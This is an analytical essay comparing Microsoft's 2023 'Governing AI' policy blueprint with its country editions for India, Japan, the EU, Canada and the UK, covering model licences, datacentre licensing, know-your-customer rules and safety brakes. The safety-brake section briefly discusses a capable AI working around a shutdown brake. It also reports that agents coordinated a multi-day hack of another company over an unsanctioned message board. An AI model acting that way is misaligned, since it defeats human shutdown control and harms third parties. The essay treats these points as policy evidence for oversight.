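# Microsoft's country editions of its "Governing AI" blueprint

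## Microsoft's May 2023 proposals for licences and safety brakes

Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, a policy paper on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence, on 25 May 2023. Its two most demanding proposals are a licence for developers of the most powerful AI models and a compulsory "safety brake", a built-in means of slowing, disengaging or shutting down an AI system that controls critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Microsoft later adapted this global paper for India, Japan and other places.

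The paper's timing owed much to GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released in March. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, built the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, and sold access to the model through its cloud service, Azure. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. According to the White House (2023), they discussed openness about AI systems, ways of testing them, and their security against attack. The paper presented several of Microsoft's commitments as a response to that meeting. The week before publication, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency, an idea Microsoft endorsed.

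"Governing AI" makes five recommendations to governments. First, they should build on existing safety frameworks, above all the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Second, they should require safety brakes. Third, they should write a legal framework that follows the layers of AI technology, with licences for the most powerful models. Fourth, they should promote transparency and give academics and nonprofits access to AI. Fifth, they should work with companies on social problems.

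### Safety brakes

The term "safety brakes" comes from lifts. In 1854 Elisha Otis won over a wary public at the New York World's Fair by cutting the cable of his own lift and letting a brake catch it. Microsoft argued that societies have made other inventions safer in the same way, with circuit breakers in houses and emergency brakes on school buses, and that AI controlling electricity, water or traffic should have similar safeguards.

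Governments would begin by deciding which systems need a brake. Plenty of AI inside a power company does not: Microsoft gave office productivity tools and customer service agents as examples of low-risk uses. For a start, it suggested looking at systems that combine four traits:

- they make decisions or take actions that affect large networks;
- they take in physical signals or direct physical equipment;
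- they work autonomously or semi-autonomously;
- they pose a significant risk of large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

The scope of the class depends heavily on the word "semi-autonomously", which Microsoft did not define. For example, an engineer who approves several hundred machine suggestions in a shift is formally in charge, but a regulator would have to decide whether that keeps the system out of the class.

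Once the government has defined the class, developers would have to build brakes into these systems, and operators would have to test and monitor them. The systems could run only in AI datacentres that a regulator has licensed for the purpose. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), set out each party's duties at each step more plainly in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September.

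Suppose a company running a regional electricity grid uses an AI to balance it. Every few seconds, the system reads sensors at substations, forecasts demand, and orders power stations and batteries to supply more or less power. Engineers watch but do not approve each order. This system has all four traits.

The regulator first puts grid-balancing systems on its list. In the United States, the Secretary of Homeland Security already identifies critical infrastructure, and the department's cybersecurity agency counts energy among 16 critical sectors. Being used in the energy sector would not be enough to put a system on the list, so a power company's billing chatbot would stay off it.

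The developer of the balancing system then has to build it to detect its own unintended behaviour, such as a series of commands that would overload a line, and to disengage. The engineers also need controls they can understand quickly, since Microsoft asked for good practice in designing for the people who use the system.

The grid company could not rely on the developer's general tests of the model, because Microsoft wanted each system reviewed in the setting where it will work. The company would have to test the balancing system on its own network, repeat the tests periodically, and prove that its staff can operate the safety brake and that people remain in control.

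Finally, the company has to run the system in a licensed datacentre, whose operator holds a separate brake in case the first one fails. In *Governing AI*, the recording of his launch speech in Washington, Smith gave the example of a power company and said that both it and the datacentre should be able to slow the model or turn it off.

The comparison with lifts is imperfect because a stopped lift is safe, but a grid that nobody is balancing is not. In the example, the brake's safety depends on what takes over, perhaps older control software or engineers who still remember how to do the job by hand. None of Microsoft's four steps specifies that fallback. A regulator could require it as part of the operator's proof of control, and would probably have to.

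Microsoft itself raised a harder problem, which was that an AI more capable than its operators might foresee how they would respond and work around the brake. In response, it cited tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude by the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, which had concluded that neither model was capable enough to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. Those results no longer settle the matter. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of another company, Hugging Face. Microsoft did concede in 2023 that tests of current models could not show that later ones would be safe, and gave this as the reason for regulating the models as well as the places where people use them.

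### Licences for models and datacentres

Microsoft wanted the law to match the structure of the technology stack, the layers that make up an AI service. Its diagram shows five layers, which it grouped into three for regulation.

| Layer | Example in 2023 | What Microsoft proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | ChatGPT, Bing Chat | Apply existing law, and give regulators more AI expertise |
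| Models | GPT-4 | Safety and security requirements before release, a licence to deploy, monitoring afterwards |
| Infrastructure | The Iowa datacentre | A licence for the operator, with duties on security, export controls and safety brakes |

Microsoft saw little need for new rules on AI applications. A bank that may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages may not do so with AI either, and blaming the AI will not be a successful defence in court. Microsoft thought agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration had too few staff who could evaluate AI systems.

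The other two layers would need new law and, preferably, a new agency to apply it. As of July 2026, Congress had still not written that law (Fortune, 2026). The agency would license only "highly capable" models, Microsoft's term for the few at the frontier of ability. Microsoft gave no figure for where that class begins. It proposed to start with a compute threshold, based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, and to move "in short order" to a capability threshold, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

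Experts shared the doubts about compute, telling Axios (2023) that more computing power does not necessarily mean more risk. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the AI startup Stability AI, said regulators should know exactly what they were measuring before they considered licences, and he wanted more money for NIST to do the measuring.

Replacing the compute threshold is also harder than Microsoft suggested. One of the licence conditions is advance notice of large training runs. Before a run, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but cannot be sure what the finished model will be able to do, and Microsoft reported that scaling models up had produced abilities nobody predicted. Some compute threshold would probably have to stay, if only to determine when developers must give notice.

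Under the other conditions, the developer would carry out a risk assessment focused on dangerous or breakthrough capabilities, then have its own and outside experts test the model extensively, with several checkpoints. The assessed risk would determine how the developer could deploy the model. Monitoring would continue after release, and the developer would have to tell the regulator promptly about anything relevant to safety. In his speech, Smith compared this process to the approval of aircraft and cars, and asked that it move quickly enough not to slow innovation.

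Microsoft proposed enforcing the regime through datacentres. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can easily send them across a border, but the facilities that produce them are much harder to hide or move because training frontier models takes huge quantities of specialised chips. The Iowa system had more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors. An operator applying for a licence would have to satisfy the regulator about its cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly its compliance with export controls. Once licensed, it would protect the models from attack, share intelligence about threats with the developer and the regulator, and control the second safety brake. Microsoft also suggested a duty to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.

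Microsoft based the last part of its proposals on banking's "know your customer" rule, which requires banks to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. It extended the rule into KY3C, short for "know your cloud, know your customer, know your content". Under "know your cloud", developers of highly capable models would use only licensed datacentres. Under "know your customer", the company dealing directly with the customer would have to know who is using the model for sensitive purposes. Microsoft left open who should collect and keep the customer data, though in his September testimony Smith pointed first to the cloud operator, and in some cases to developers and application companies. Under "know your content", the public would see labels on video, audio and images that AI has made or altered.

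### Whether licences protect incumbents

Microsoft stood to benefit from these rules. It rented out the kind of datacentre that would need a licence, and it had a large investment in the developer of the best-known model. Smith anticipated the objection, telling his audience in Washington that "We fit in at every layer" before insisting that the plan was not just about big companies.

The cost of compliance was one reason for suspicion. GeekWire's report on the speech pointed out that, by Microsoft's own count, the company had nearly 350 people working on AI governance, and few others could match that when dealing with a licensing agency. The economist Joshua Gans, writing about Altman's version of the idea, described how a startup could have to look for investors while facing the risks and delays of licensing, under criteria that established firms had influenced. Senator Josh Hawley, whose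 own framework included licences, also worried about the burden, telling Axios that a regime only the major corporations could comply with "would defeat the purpose".

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Verge that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise". Companies could then carry on as before, she said, without facing real liability when their systems went wrong.

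Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft: Advanced A.I. models need government regulation*, observed on the day Microsoft published its proposals that developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, could hardly meet a know-your-customer rule, since they have no control over who uses the software or for what. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) said in a subheading that the giants wanted to hold back open-source competitors. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, wrote that the lobbying for licences could be seen as regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own interests. They also doubted that licensing would work for long, because they estimated that Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, had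 cost less than a million dollars to train, and costs were falling.

Google and IBM did not want licences and preferred to leave AI to existing agencies. IBM warned the White House that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" for the many firms that contribute to an AI product. The big companies therefore did not share one plan to keep competitors out of the market, but their disagreement is little evidence of who would have gained from Microsoft's plan.

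Microsoft replied in the paper that the operator of a licensed datacentre need not be a giant cloud provider, because operators of critical infrastructure might build their own facilities and qualify "in their own right". It said model developers would have several licensed vendors to choose from, or could build and license their own cloud.

This does answer one version of the objection. Nothing in the proposal caps the number of licences, so a licence would not be a monopoly. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, later argued in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that radio licences had ended up protecting the businesses that held them, and he expected the same of AI licences. The parallel is loose because radio spectrum is scarce and two stations cannot share a frequency, whereas a regulator could license every AI developer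 that meets the standard.

The grid company in the example above could, in principle, run its own licensed datacentre, but it might not be able to afford one. It would have to pay for security staff, safety architecture and reporting systems for the sake of a handful of AI applications, while Microsoft could spread the same costs over all of Azure's customers. The licensing proposal contains no lighter terms for small applicants. My guess is that most utilities would rent from a licensed cloud, which Microsoft sells, though some very large ones would not.

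For developers of models, the high threshold is a better defence than anything in the reply. In 2023 a firm that could train a rival to GPT-4 was already spending heavily on chips and engineers, and a licence would have added comparatively little to its costs. Smaller developers would not have needed one. But this protection weakens over time, and the move to a capability threshold would speed that up. If training costs keep falling, as Kapoor and Narayanan expected, smaller and smaller developers will reach any fixed level of capability, and each will then need a licence designed for the largest firms.

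The reply does not help with open models. Microsoft wanted highly capable models to run only in licensed datacentres. A developer that publishes its weights cannot promise this, because anyone can copy them to any large enough machine, so it could never qualify in its own right, however careful it was. Microsoft came close to defending that outcome elsewhere in the paper, where it wrote that many experts consider secrecy about weights essential for security. That may be a good reason to keep the strongest models closed, but it is also an admission that the licences would shut out some of Microsoft's competitors.

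## The India and Japan editions, August to October 2023

Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for India* on 24 August 2023 and *Governing AI: A Blueprint for Japan* on 5 October. Both follow the structure of the global paper from May, with a foreword by Brad Smith, a part on governance and a part on Microsoft's own practice. Most of the governance part repeats the global paper word for word. Both editions add a third part on local uses of AI, in which every case involves a Microsoft product or partnership.

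### Licences stay, except in the forewords

The India and Japan editions kept the licensing regime almost unchanged. In both, Microsoft endorsed Sam Altman's call for licences and supported "the establishment of a new regulator" to issue them. It kept the compute threshold, every condition for a licence, the licensed AI datacentres and all of KY3C. The four steps towards safety brakes are also the same, including the reference to Elisha Otis and his lift.

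The edits to the licensing passage mostly removed American references. In May, Microsoft had illustrated GPT-4's abilities with a speech in the style of Franklin Roosevelt. It now replaced his name with "a famous historical figure" and shortened "U.S. developers", whose safety standards it had praised, to "developers". It also changed enforcing "such a regime" to enforcing "these frameworks", which sounds milder, but the next sentence still calls for a licensing regime.

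The same wording had different implications in India and Japan, though. OpenAI and the supercomputer on which it trained GPT-4 were both in the United States, within reach of an American regulator. An Indian or Japanese regulator could have licensed the running of GPT-4 in local datacentres, but would have found it much harder to demand notice of a training run and checkpoints during it. Microsoft did not explain in either paper which country's licence would come first, or what would happen if two regulators disagreed about a model.

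The forewords contain a partial answer. Smith asked for an international framework in which a system that one country certifies as safe can qualify in another. India could then accept an American certificate and have its own regulator concentrate on datacentres and infrastructure. This would cost less than a second full review, but it would give India little say over the models its people use. Microsoft did not discuss this issue, which is probably the most important question about the scheme for a country that imports most of its frontier AI.

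The forewords to the India and Japan editions don't mention licences. In May, Smith's foreword had explained the licences for models, the licensed datacentres and KY3C, and had said that a new government agency would be the best body to apply the rules. In *India's AI Opportunity*, the India foreword as a blog post, Smith cut the five recommendations to a bulleted list. Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Japan*, the Japanese equivalent, has the same list. An official who read only the foreword would have learned that Microsoft wanted compulsory safety brakes and a "broader legal and regulatory framework", but not that the framework included licences. Microsoft may only have wanted to avoid repetition, but it added new paragraphs on diplomacy and a fellowship programme to both forewords.

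### What Microsoft replaced

The table sets out the main differences between the governance parts of the three papers.

| Passage | Global paper | India edition | Japan edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government purchasing | An executive order making suppliers of critical AI attest that they follow NIST's framework | Governments "could explore" such requirements | Same wording as India |
| Who identifies critical infrastructure | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with 16 sectors | No authority named | No authority named here; a law covering 14 sectors appears under another recommendation |
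| Example of existing law covering AI | Discrimination in mortgage lending | None | A copyright exception for machine learning |
| Agencies needing AI experts | US drug and aviation regulators | Indian drug and aviation regulators | An unnamed medicines regulator and the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau |
| Licences and a new regulator | Proposed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Public-private partnerships | The Christchurch Call and the defence of Ukraine | NASSCOM's guidance on responsible AI | The Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto |

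Microsoft's proposals weakened most clearly on government purchasing. In May, it described how an executive order could work, with a new programme office at NIST, standard contract language and training for the officials who buy AI. In the country editions, it asked governments only to explore such requirements. It could have described an Indian equivalent of the order but did not.

The governance part also left out Microsoft's May commitment to have experts from outside the product team try to break each high-risk system before deployment. Microsoft had made that commitment to the White House, but it was not specific to the United States, and an Indian or Japanese customer would have had the same reason to want it. The passage added material on a forthcoming international standard for managing AI and on the Frontier Model Forum, a group that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had launched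 in July to work on safety practices for highly capable models.

Elsewhere the editing was careless. Both papers mention Microsoft's facilities in Iowa "described above", although Microsoft had deleted Iowa from the description. Both say that AI tools for nonprofits came out "last week", a phrase left over from May. Both credit much of the technology industry's success to universities "across the country", meaning the United States. Microsoft had removed the sentence that made this clear, so an Indian reader would naturally take the phrase to mean India.

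The largest piece of American material kept in the India and Japan editions is the National AI Research Resource, a proposed US facility that would give academics computing power and data. In both editions, support for the facility is the first of Microsoft's three commitments on access to AI. In the global paper, published in May, Microsoft wanted to open it to "allied nations" and named Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In the country editions, it wanted access for academic institutions "internationally". This was better for India, which the May list had left out, but it meant that Japan was no longer named, even in the Japan edition.

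### The Indian material and India's policy

Microsoft added most of its Indian references to the text around the proposals and did not change the proposals themselves. Under the first recommendation, it cited the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The strategy had identified a lack of skilled people, too little investment in research and a need for further rules on data. Microsoft also noted that India was aligning its draft AI standards with international ones, and that a draft report from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had raised the need to assess how existing laws apply to AI.

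The second recommendation has no Indian content. Microsoft removed the American passage on critical infrastructure without replacing it, so the first step towards safety brakes is for "the government" to define the class of systems, with no suggestion of which part of the government should do it. That would have been one of the first practical questions for an Indian civil servant.

Microsoft also gave less support for its argument that existing law already covers most applications. The India edition dropped the mortgage example, and Microsoft said only in general terms that India has many laws protecting the public, in fields such as privacy and telecoms. It did name the new Digital Personal Data Protection Act and said it would "inform the way AI is developed and used", but gave no example of a duty that an AI developer would face.

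Microsoft partnered with NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's trade body. It had contributed to NASSCOM's toolkit for responsible AI and supported its guidelines on generative AI, which list likely harms and propose obligations for the companies involved. Microsoft's main example of AI governance in practice in India was therefore industry guidance that it had helped to produce. Such guidance is useful, but it lacks the force of a regulator that can refuse a licence.

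India's National Data Governance Framework Policy was a poor example for Microsoft's argument about academic research. Microsoft was arguing that academics could not afford enough computing power, and it gave the policy as an example of other countries' "similar and substantial interest" in something like the American research facility. But the words it quoted from the policy are about building "a large repository of Indian datasets". Datasets are only part of what the American facility would supply, and the quotation does not mention computing power.

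India matters most in the foreword, where Smith pointed to its presidency of the G20, its chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI and its place in the Quad, the grouping of India, Japan, Australia and the United States. He predicted that many countries would look to "India's leadership and example on AI regulation". Six weeks later he made the same prediction about Japan in nearly the same words.

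In April 2023 the Indian government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Four months later, Microsoft's licensing proposal in the India edition called for a new law and a new regulator. The edition's governance part does not mention the government's statement, and so offers no argument for changing course.

The government was divided, however. Around the same time, the electronics ministry published its plan for a Digital India Act, which according to the Carnegie Endowment referred specifically to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". Microsoft cited the Act, which was not yet law, and described it as an attempt at "an integrated regulatory framework for AI", with the strictest requirements for the systems that posed the greatest risk to safety and security.

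The safety brakes could plausibly have fitted within the planned Act, since an AI that runs a power grid is high-risk by almost any definition. The licences fitted less well. Rules for high-risk systems usually depend on how the AI is used, whereas Microsoft wanted to license highly capable models for what they can do, whatever their use. A regulator could treat high capability as a risk in itself, but Microsoft would have had to make that case for India specifically. The licensing proposal thus went beyond what the ministry was planning, and it conflicted with what ministers had told Parliament. Even so, the government later sought to require permission for models in an advisory of March 2024, which it withdrew under criticism.

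The India edition contains a misplaced passage from the Japan edition. Right after its sentences on Indian law, Microsoft quoted "the Japanese Government" on the need for agile regulation, from a white paper "drafted by the liberal democratic party". This was a misattribution, because the Liberal Democratic Party was Japan's ruling party, not its government. In the Japan edition, Microsoft attributed the quotation correctly and used the Digital India Act as its example from abroad. The India edition's bibliography also lists an article about Indonesia's AI industry. Microsoft appears to have used shared material for several Asian countries.

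### The Japanese material and Japan's policy

Microsoft opened the Japan edition with the country's shrinking and ageing workforce, and argued that Japan would need AI to keep its economy growing. Ageing also comes up in the case studies. For example, FRONTEO was developing a system to help diagnose dementia from five to ten minutes of a patient's conversation, and Osaka Prefecture was introducing a chatbot in the form of a dog to keep older people company. The governance proposals between the foreword and the case studies do not address ageing. Microsoft treated it as a reason to use AI, but did not ask whether it was also a reason to regulate AI differently, for instance where a short-staffed hospital might rely heavily on a diagnostic tool.

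The foreword also praises Japan's work as G7 president, including its launch of the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries were drawing up common principles for AI. Microsoft wrote that a ministerial statement in September had endorsed a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Microsoft wanted much the same organisations to be licensed. A code of conduct sets out how companies should behave, while a licence lets a regulator stop them if they don't comply. Following the code could, for example, be a condition of the licence, but Microsoft did not connect the two, and the governance part does not mention the Hiroshima process.

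The Japan edition describes the country's domestic plan for AI. The government was revising three sets of guidelines, from 2017, 2019 and 2022, and intended to issue new ones by the end of 2023. The new guidelines would take a risk-based approach, set a baseline for developers, deployers and users of AI, and call for "agile governance", meaning rules that can change as quickly as the technology does. The Liberal Democratic Party's AI White Paper of April 2023 had also called for agile governance, along with measures to spread the use of AI and new approaches to regulation in high-risk sectors such as education.

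Microsoft praised the agile approach and proposed licences in the same paper. The two could work together. Parliament could pass a short law and leave the threshold and the tests to a regulator, who would revise them as models improved. Microsoft's plan to move from a compute threshold to one based on capability would need a similar arrangement. But the law and the regulator would have to come first, and everything in Microsoft's own account of the government's AI plans points towards guidelines, even though the company had a strong incentive to show that its proposal fitted them. On that evidence, the licensing proposal suited Japan less well than India, where at least one ministry was planning binding rules for high-risk AI.

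To show existing law at work in Japan, Microsoft replaced the global paper's mortgage example, in which the law restrains people who use AI, with a law that gives AI developers more freedom. Japan changed its copyright law in 2018 so that machine learning could draw on protected works, and in 2023 the Agency for Cultural Affairs held a public briefing that covered this exception. The example supports Microsoft's stated point that Japan can adapt its statutes quickly, but it is little evidence of whether those statutes protect the public.

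Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 covers 14 critical infrastructure sectors and sets up a screening system. Microsoft wrote that the screening might extend to AI tools on which those sectors' operations depend. The Act offered a better legal basis for safety brakes and could have replaced the American list of 16 sectors in the safety-brake passage. Microsoft instead put it under the first recommendation, among the national strategies, and left the safety-brake passage without any Japanese content.

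Readers therefore have to make the link themselves. A government that already screens important tools in these sectors could check for a working brake at the same time. It would need to widen the purpose of the screening, because the Act is about national security and a safety brake mainly protects against an AI's own unintended behaviour. This would have been a more modest proposal than a new regulator, and probably easier for Tokyo to accept.

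One of the case studies could have tested the idea. The energy company JERA was working with Microsoft on a system to analyse live data from power plants, predict faults and help staff decide more quickly. As Microsoft described it, the system mostly gives people information, so it might fall outside the class that needs a brake. If JERA later let it adjust a plant's output without human approval, it would probably fall inside that class. Microsoft presented the project as a way to cut downtime and emissions and did not mention brakes.

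### The local response

Indian news outlets covered the paper at once, mostly by listing its five recommendations. Much of the text came from the news agency IANS, including Lokmat Times' *Microsoft's Brad Smith shares 5-point blueprint for India's AI opportunity* (2023) and Telangana Today's *Brad Smith of Microsoft presents five-point blueprint for harnessing India’s AI potential*. Jose's *Microsoft Releases a Five-Point Blueprint For India’s AI Governance* (2023), for Entrepreneur India, drew on Smith's blog post and gave Microsoft's figure of nearly 350 responsible-AI staff below the headline. Digital Watch's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith shares blueprint for India’s AI governance*, a short summary on a policy site, reported that Microsoft supported the Digital India Act, but the governance part of the paper describes the planned Act without endorsing it.

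Some Indian journalists read past the foreword and found the licensing proposal. The Northlines reported that Microsoft wanted a licensing regime for powerful models, with deployment in licensed datacentres and monitoring afterwards, using phrases taken directly from the paper's diagram of its proposed rules. It also mentioned Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI, but did not ask whether the company would gain from the licences. ATREE, a conservation group whose mapping of north-eastern India is one of the paper's case studies, posted a link to another article, *Microsoft’s Blueprint For AI Governance In India*, whose full headline includes "Licensing For Credibility".

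Smith promoted the ideas in person at the B20, the business forum attached to India's G20 presidency. Neowin reported that he called for a "regulatory blueprint" to keep AI under human control and wanted users of AI to know their customers. This was again Microsoft making its own case, so it is not evidence of how Indians received the ideas.

Commentary on the paper is very hard to find, and no Indian policy group, lawyer or technology writer seems to have published a named reply to it. Indian experts discussed AI regulation widely in 2023, but general opinions about whether India needs an AI law are not responses to Microsoft's proposal.

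In Japan even the news coverage is scarce. Microsoft issued a full translation, Microsoft's *AI のガバナンス* (2023), and, the day after the English version, a press release, Microsoft Japan's *AIの活用や開発、規制に関する国際的なルール作りに向けた提言をまとめたレポートを公開* (2023). The release's title presents the paper as a set of proposals for international rules on AI, which suited Japan's G7 presidency that year. Its text repeats the five recommendations, including compulsory safety brakes, but doesn't mention licences. No named Japanese response to the paper has come to light, although some may exist in print or behind paywalls. The silence doesn't show agreement in either country, since most of the publicity left out licences, the part of the proposal that people were likeliest to dispute.

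## The European, Canadian and UK editions, from June 2023

Microsoft adapted its proposals for the European Union first, five weeks after the global paper and eight weeks before the India edition. The reports for the EU, Canada and the UK are organized differently from those for India and Japan. Most of their pages explain AI and promote its uses, often with Microsoft's own products, and a shorter chapter by Brad Smith covers governance. That chapter is eight pages long in the Canada edition. In the UK edition, governance takes up 12 of 60 pages, including two about elections.

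Smith condensed each of the five recommendations to a few paragraphs. He kept Microsoft's call for licences but left out the compute threshold, the advance notice of large training runs and most of the other conditions a developer would have to meet to get one.

### The European chapter and the draft AI Act

Microsoft published Smith's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* on 29 June 2023, the day he spoke on the subject in Brussels. The European Parliament had recently voted on the AI Act, and the EU's institutions were negotiating the final text. The draft put heavy duties on developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and Smith explained how each of his five points fitted the draft.

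Microsoft's proposals did fit much of the draft Act. The draft required these developers to test their systems, reduce the risks and keep monitoring after release, and Smith supported all of this. He promised that Microsoft would test all its AI systems before release without waiting for the Act. He also backed the draft's rule that people should be able to recognise AI-generated content, and suggested building on a technical standard that Microsoft had helped to develop for recording where images and videos come from. He wrote that EU authorities buying high-risk AI could require suppliers to prove through outside audits that they met international standards, which was more specific than what Microsoft would say about government purchasing in India and Japan.

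The European chapter condenses the global paper's passage on safety brakes and makes it less clear. Under the global paper's four steps, developers build the brakes and operators test them, but the European chapter makes operators responsible for both. A grid company that buys its balancing system from a software firm may not be able to build a brake into it, so under the European chapter it would have to get one from the supplier by contract.

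Smith acknowledged that the draft Act had no know-your-customer rules, but he thought such rules would be "key to meeting both the spirit and obligations of the act". He did not say which obligations. The best candidate is probably the duty to reduce risks, since a developer can do little about misuse if it doesn't know who its customers are. That is a reason for a company to check its customers as one way of complying, but it doesn't show that the law should require every company to do so.

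In the passage on models, Smith asked for "new regulations" for the highly capable ones and "obligations" for the operators of the infrastructure, and did not mention a new agency. He raised licences for models only at the end, when he proposed that licences and safety brakes should be "key elements" of a voluntary code that the G7 countries were discussing. Governments would then write the code into their national systems. Because the code was voluntary, licences would be mandatory only if governments took that step. This approach let Microsoft keep asking for licences without asking the EU to add them to the Act in the middle of negotiations, although Smith did not give that as his reason.

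### The Canada edition

Microsoft's *AI in Canada* followed on 29 November 2023. The launch post reproduces most of the foreword by Chris Barry, president of Microsoft Canada, who called the government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act "a crucial step in responsible regulation". The government had introduced the Act in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, but the original bill left that term to be defined in later regulations.

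In the governance chapter of the Canadian edition, Microsoft mostly substituted the Canadian bill for the AI Act. Smith had written in the European edition that dividing responsibility between the companies in an AI supply chain was not always easy, "as discussions in the EU have demonstrated"; the Canadian edition cited discussions in Canada instead. Like the AI Act, the Canadian bill lacked know-your-customer rules, and Microsoft again called them key to the bill's "spirit and obligations". Microsoft also repeated its suggestion about audits for government suppliers, replacing "the EU" with "Canada".

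Microsoft proposed safety brakes more tentatively in the Canadian edition than in the European one. In the European edition, the government "would" define the class of systems that need a brake, new laws "would" require the brakes, and the government "would" then make operators test them. Microsoft changed all three to "could" in the Canadian edition but kept the next sentence, in which these systems "would be deployed only in licensed AI datacenters". Read literally, the Canadian edition therefore makes the brakes optional but still requires licensed datacentres, probably because of careless editing.

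Microsoft added some Canadian material. It mentioned a responsible AI commitment it had made to the federal procurement department, offered regulators hands-on experience with the technology, and praised Canada's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI systems.

Microsoft also updated the passage on the G7, which had issued a code of conduct in October. It called the code "meaningful progress", then repeated its June request that licences and safety brakes be key elements of a G7 code. It did not say whether the finished code contained them, or what it wanted the G7 to do if it didn't.

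The edition's account of the bill was soon out of date. On 28 November, the day before the edition appeared, the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, wrote to the parliamentary committee studying the bill to propose amendments. The proposed amendments listed types of high-impact system and added rules for general-purpose AI, which has many uses. Those rules came closer than anything in the original bill to Microsoft's idea of regulating models as well as applications. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) found the minister's guidance helpful but pointed out that it had no legal effect, and asked for a much more precise list in the law.

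### The UK edition

Microsoft launched *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the UK* in February 2024. The launch post is undated, but Microsoft (2024) filed it under that month on its UK news site. Parts of the paper are older than the launch. It praises the government for holding the first global summit on AI safety, which took place in November 2023, but two pages later calls the summit "upcoming".

The UK government had set out its AI policy in a white paper in March 2023. Existing regulators would apply a common set of principles to AI in their own fields, and the government did not plan an AI law. Developers would face measures that Walker Morris, a law firm, described in early 2024 as "voluntary (for now)". The government had also set up an AI Safety Institute to study the risks of advanced models, but had not given it regulatory powers.

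Microsoft called the white paper's principles a "durable foundation" and welcomed the plan to have existing regulators apply existing law, which matched its own view of how to regulate applications. But it wrote that "attention is required at the other layers of the technology stack", meaning the most capable models and the datacentres behind them. This implied that the government had a policy for one of Microsoft's three layers and little more than voluntary measures for the other two. Microsoft did not discuss why ministers had held back or offer any evidence that the voluntary measures were failing. It relied on its general argument from May 2023 that regulation should follow the structure of the technology.

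The UK edition's wording on highly capable models looks like a retreat. In his foreword to the global paper, Smith asked for new regulations and licensing for these models, but the matching sentence in the UK edition mentions only "new regulations". The cut had nothing to do with the British government's dislike of new rules, since Smith had already used the shorter wording in the European chapter and Microsoft had repeated it in Canada.

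Microsoft still supported licences. In its diagram of the proposed rules, a highly capable model needs a licence for deployment and has to run in a licensed datacentre. Smith's closing section again asks for licences in the G7 code. Microsoft also listed support for "a licensing regime for highly capable models" on a page of company commitments. A British official could reasonably have taken that pledge to be about American law, because the page sets Microsoft's promises beside those that companies had made to the White House, and one promise is to work with the US National Science Foundation.

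Microsoft did not say who in Britain would issue the licences. It proposed no new national agency in the UK edition, and suggested only that high-risk systems might need new international agencies modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organisation. Microsoft left the same gap in the governance chapters for Europe and Canada, but supported a new regulator in the India and Japan editions.

Smith had gone further in person in 2023, when he told a conference of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, that "in Microsoft's view, there should be a licence". According to Microsoft's *‘Eyes wide open’*, an account of the event, he also called for an authority to decide on licences. Leaving the authority out of the UK edition avoided a direct clash with the white paper, but it left Microsoft's proposal incomplete, because the regulators the white paper relied on mostly dealt with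 particular uses of AI or areas of law, and none had the job of approving models.

The UK edition also gave less emphasis to know-your-customer rules. There was no British bill to compare them with, so Microsoft presented KY3C mainly as something it would help its customers apply. It came closer to requesting a law on content labels, where it saw "benefit in requiring" them on AI-generated audio and video.

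### The £2.5 billion investment

The UK edition also describes Microsoft's plan to spend £2.5 billion on British AI datacentres over three years. Microsoft had announced the plan on 30 November 2023, when its UK chief executive, Clare Barclay, showed the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, round a building site in west London. The company said this was its largest investment in its 40 years in the UK. The plan would more than double Microsoft's datacentre footprint in the country and bring in over 20,000 advanced graphics processors by 2026, about twice as many as Microsoft had reported for the Iowa system behind GPT-4. Microsoft also promised to train a million people in AI skills.

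The announcement comes two pages before the governance chapter, but Microsoft did not connect the two, even though its proposals would regulate datacentres of this kind. It promised to run the new datacentres in line with "industry-leading responsible AI practices" and to work with the AI Safety Institute on improving those practices. It did not explain how it would operate the second safety brake in them, or offer to let the institute inspect their security.

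The edition does not make Microsoft's investment conditional on policy. But when ministers read its regulatory advice, the company had just promised them a very large sum, and it would own many of the country's licensed datacentres if they followed the advice.

### What the reused text shows

Smith argued that countries should accept each other's safety certificates, using the example of an aeroplane, which does not need a refit halfway through an international flight. In the European chapter, the plane flies from Brussels to New York. It leaves from Delhi in the India edition, Tokyo in the Japan edition and London in the UK edition, but still from Brussels in the Canada edition.

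Microsoft left other traces of its copying:

- A large pull quote in the UK edition promises to test AI systems "Even before the AI Act is implemented". Britain had left the EU and had no AI Act of its own. The sentence comes from the European chapter, and Microsoft had cut it from the UK text but not from the page design.
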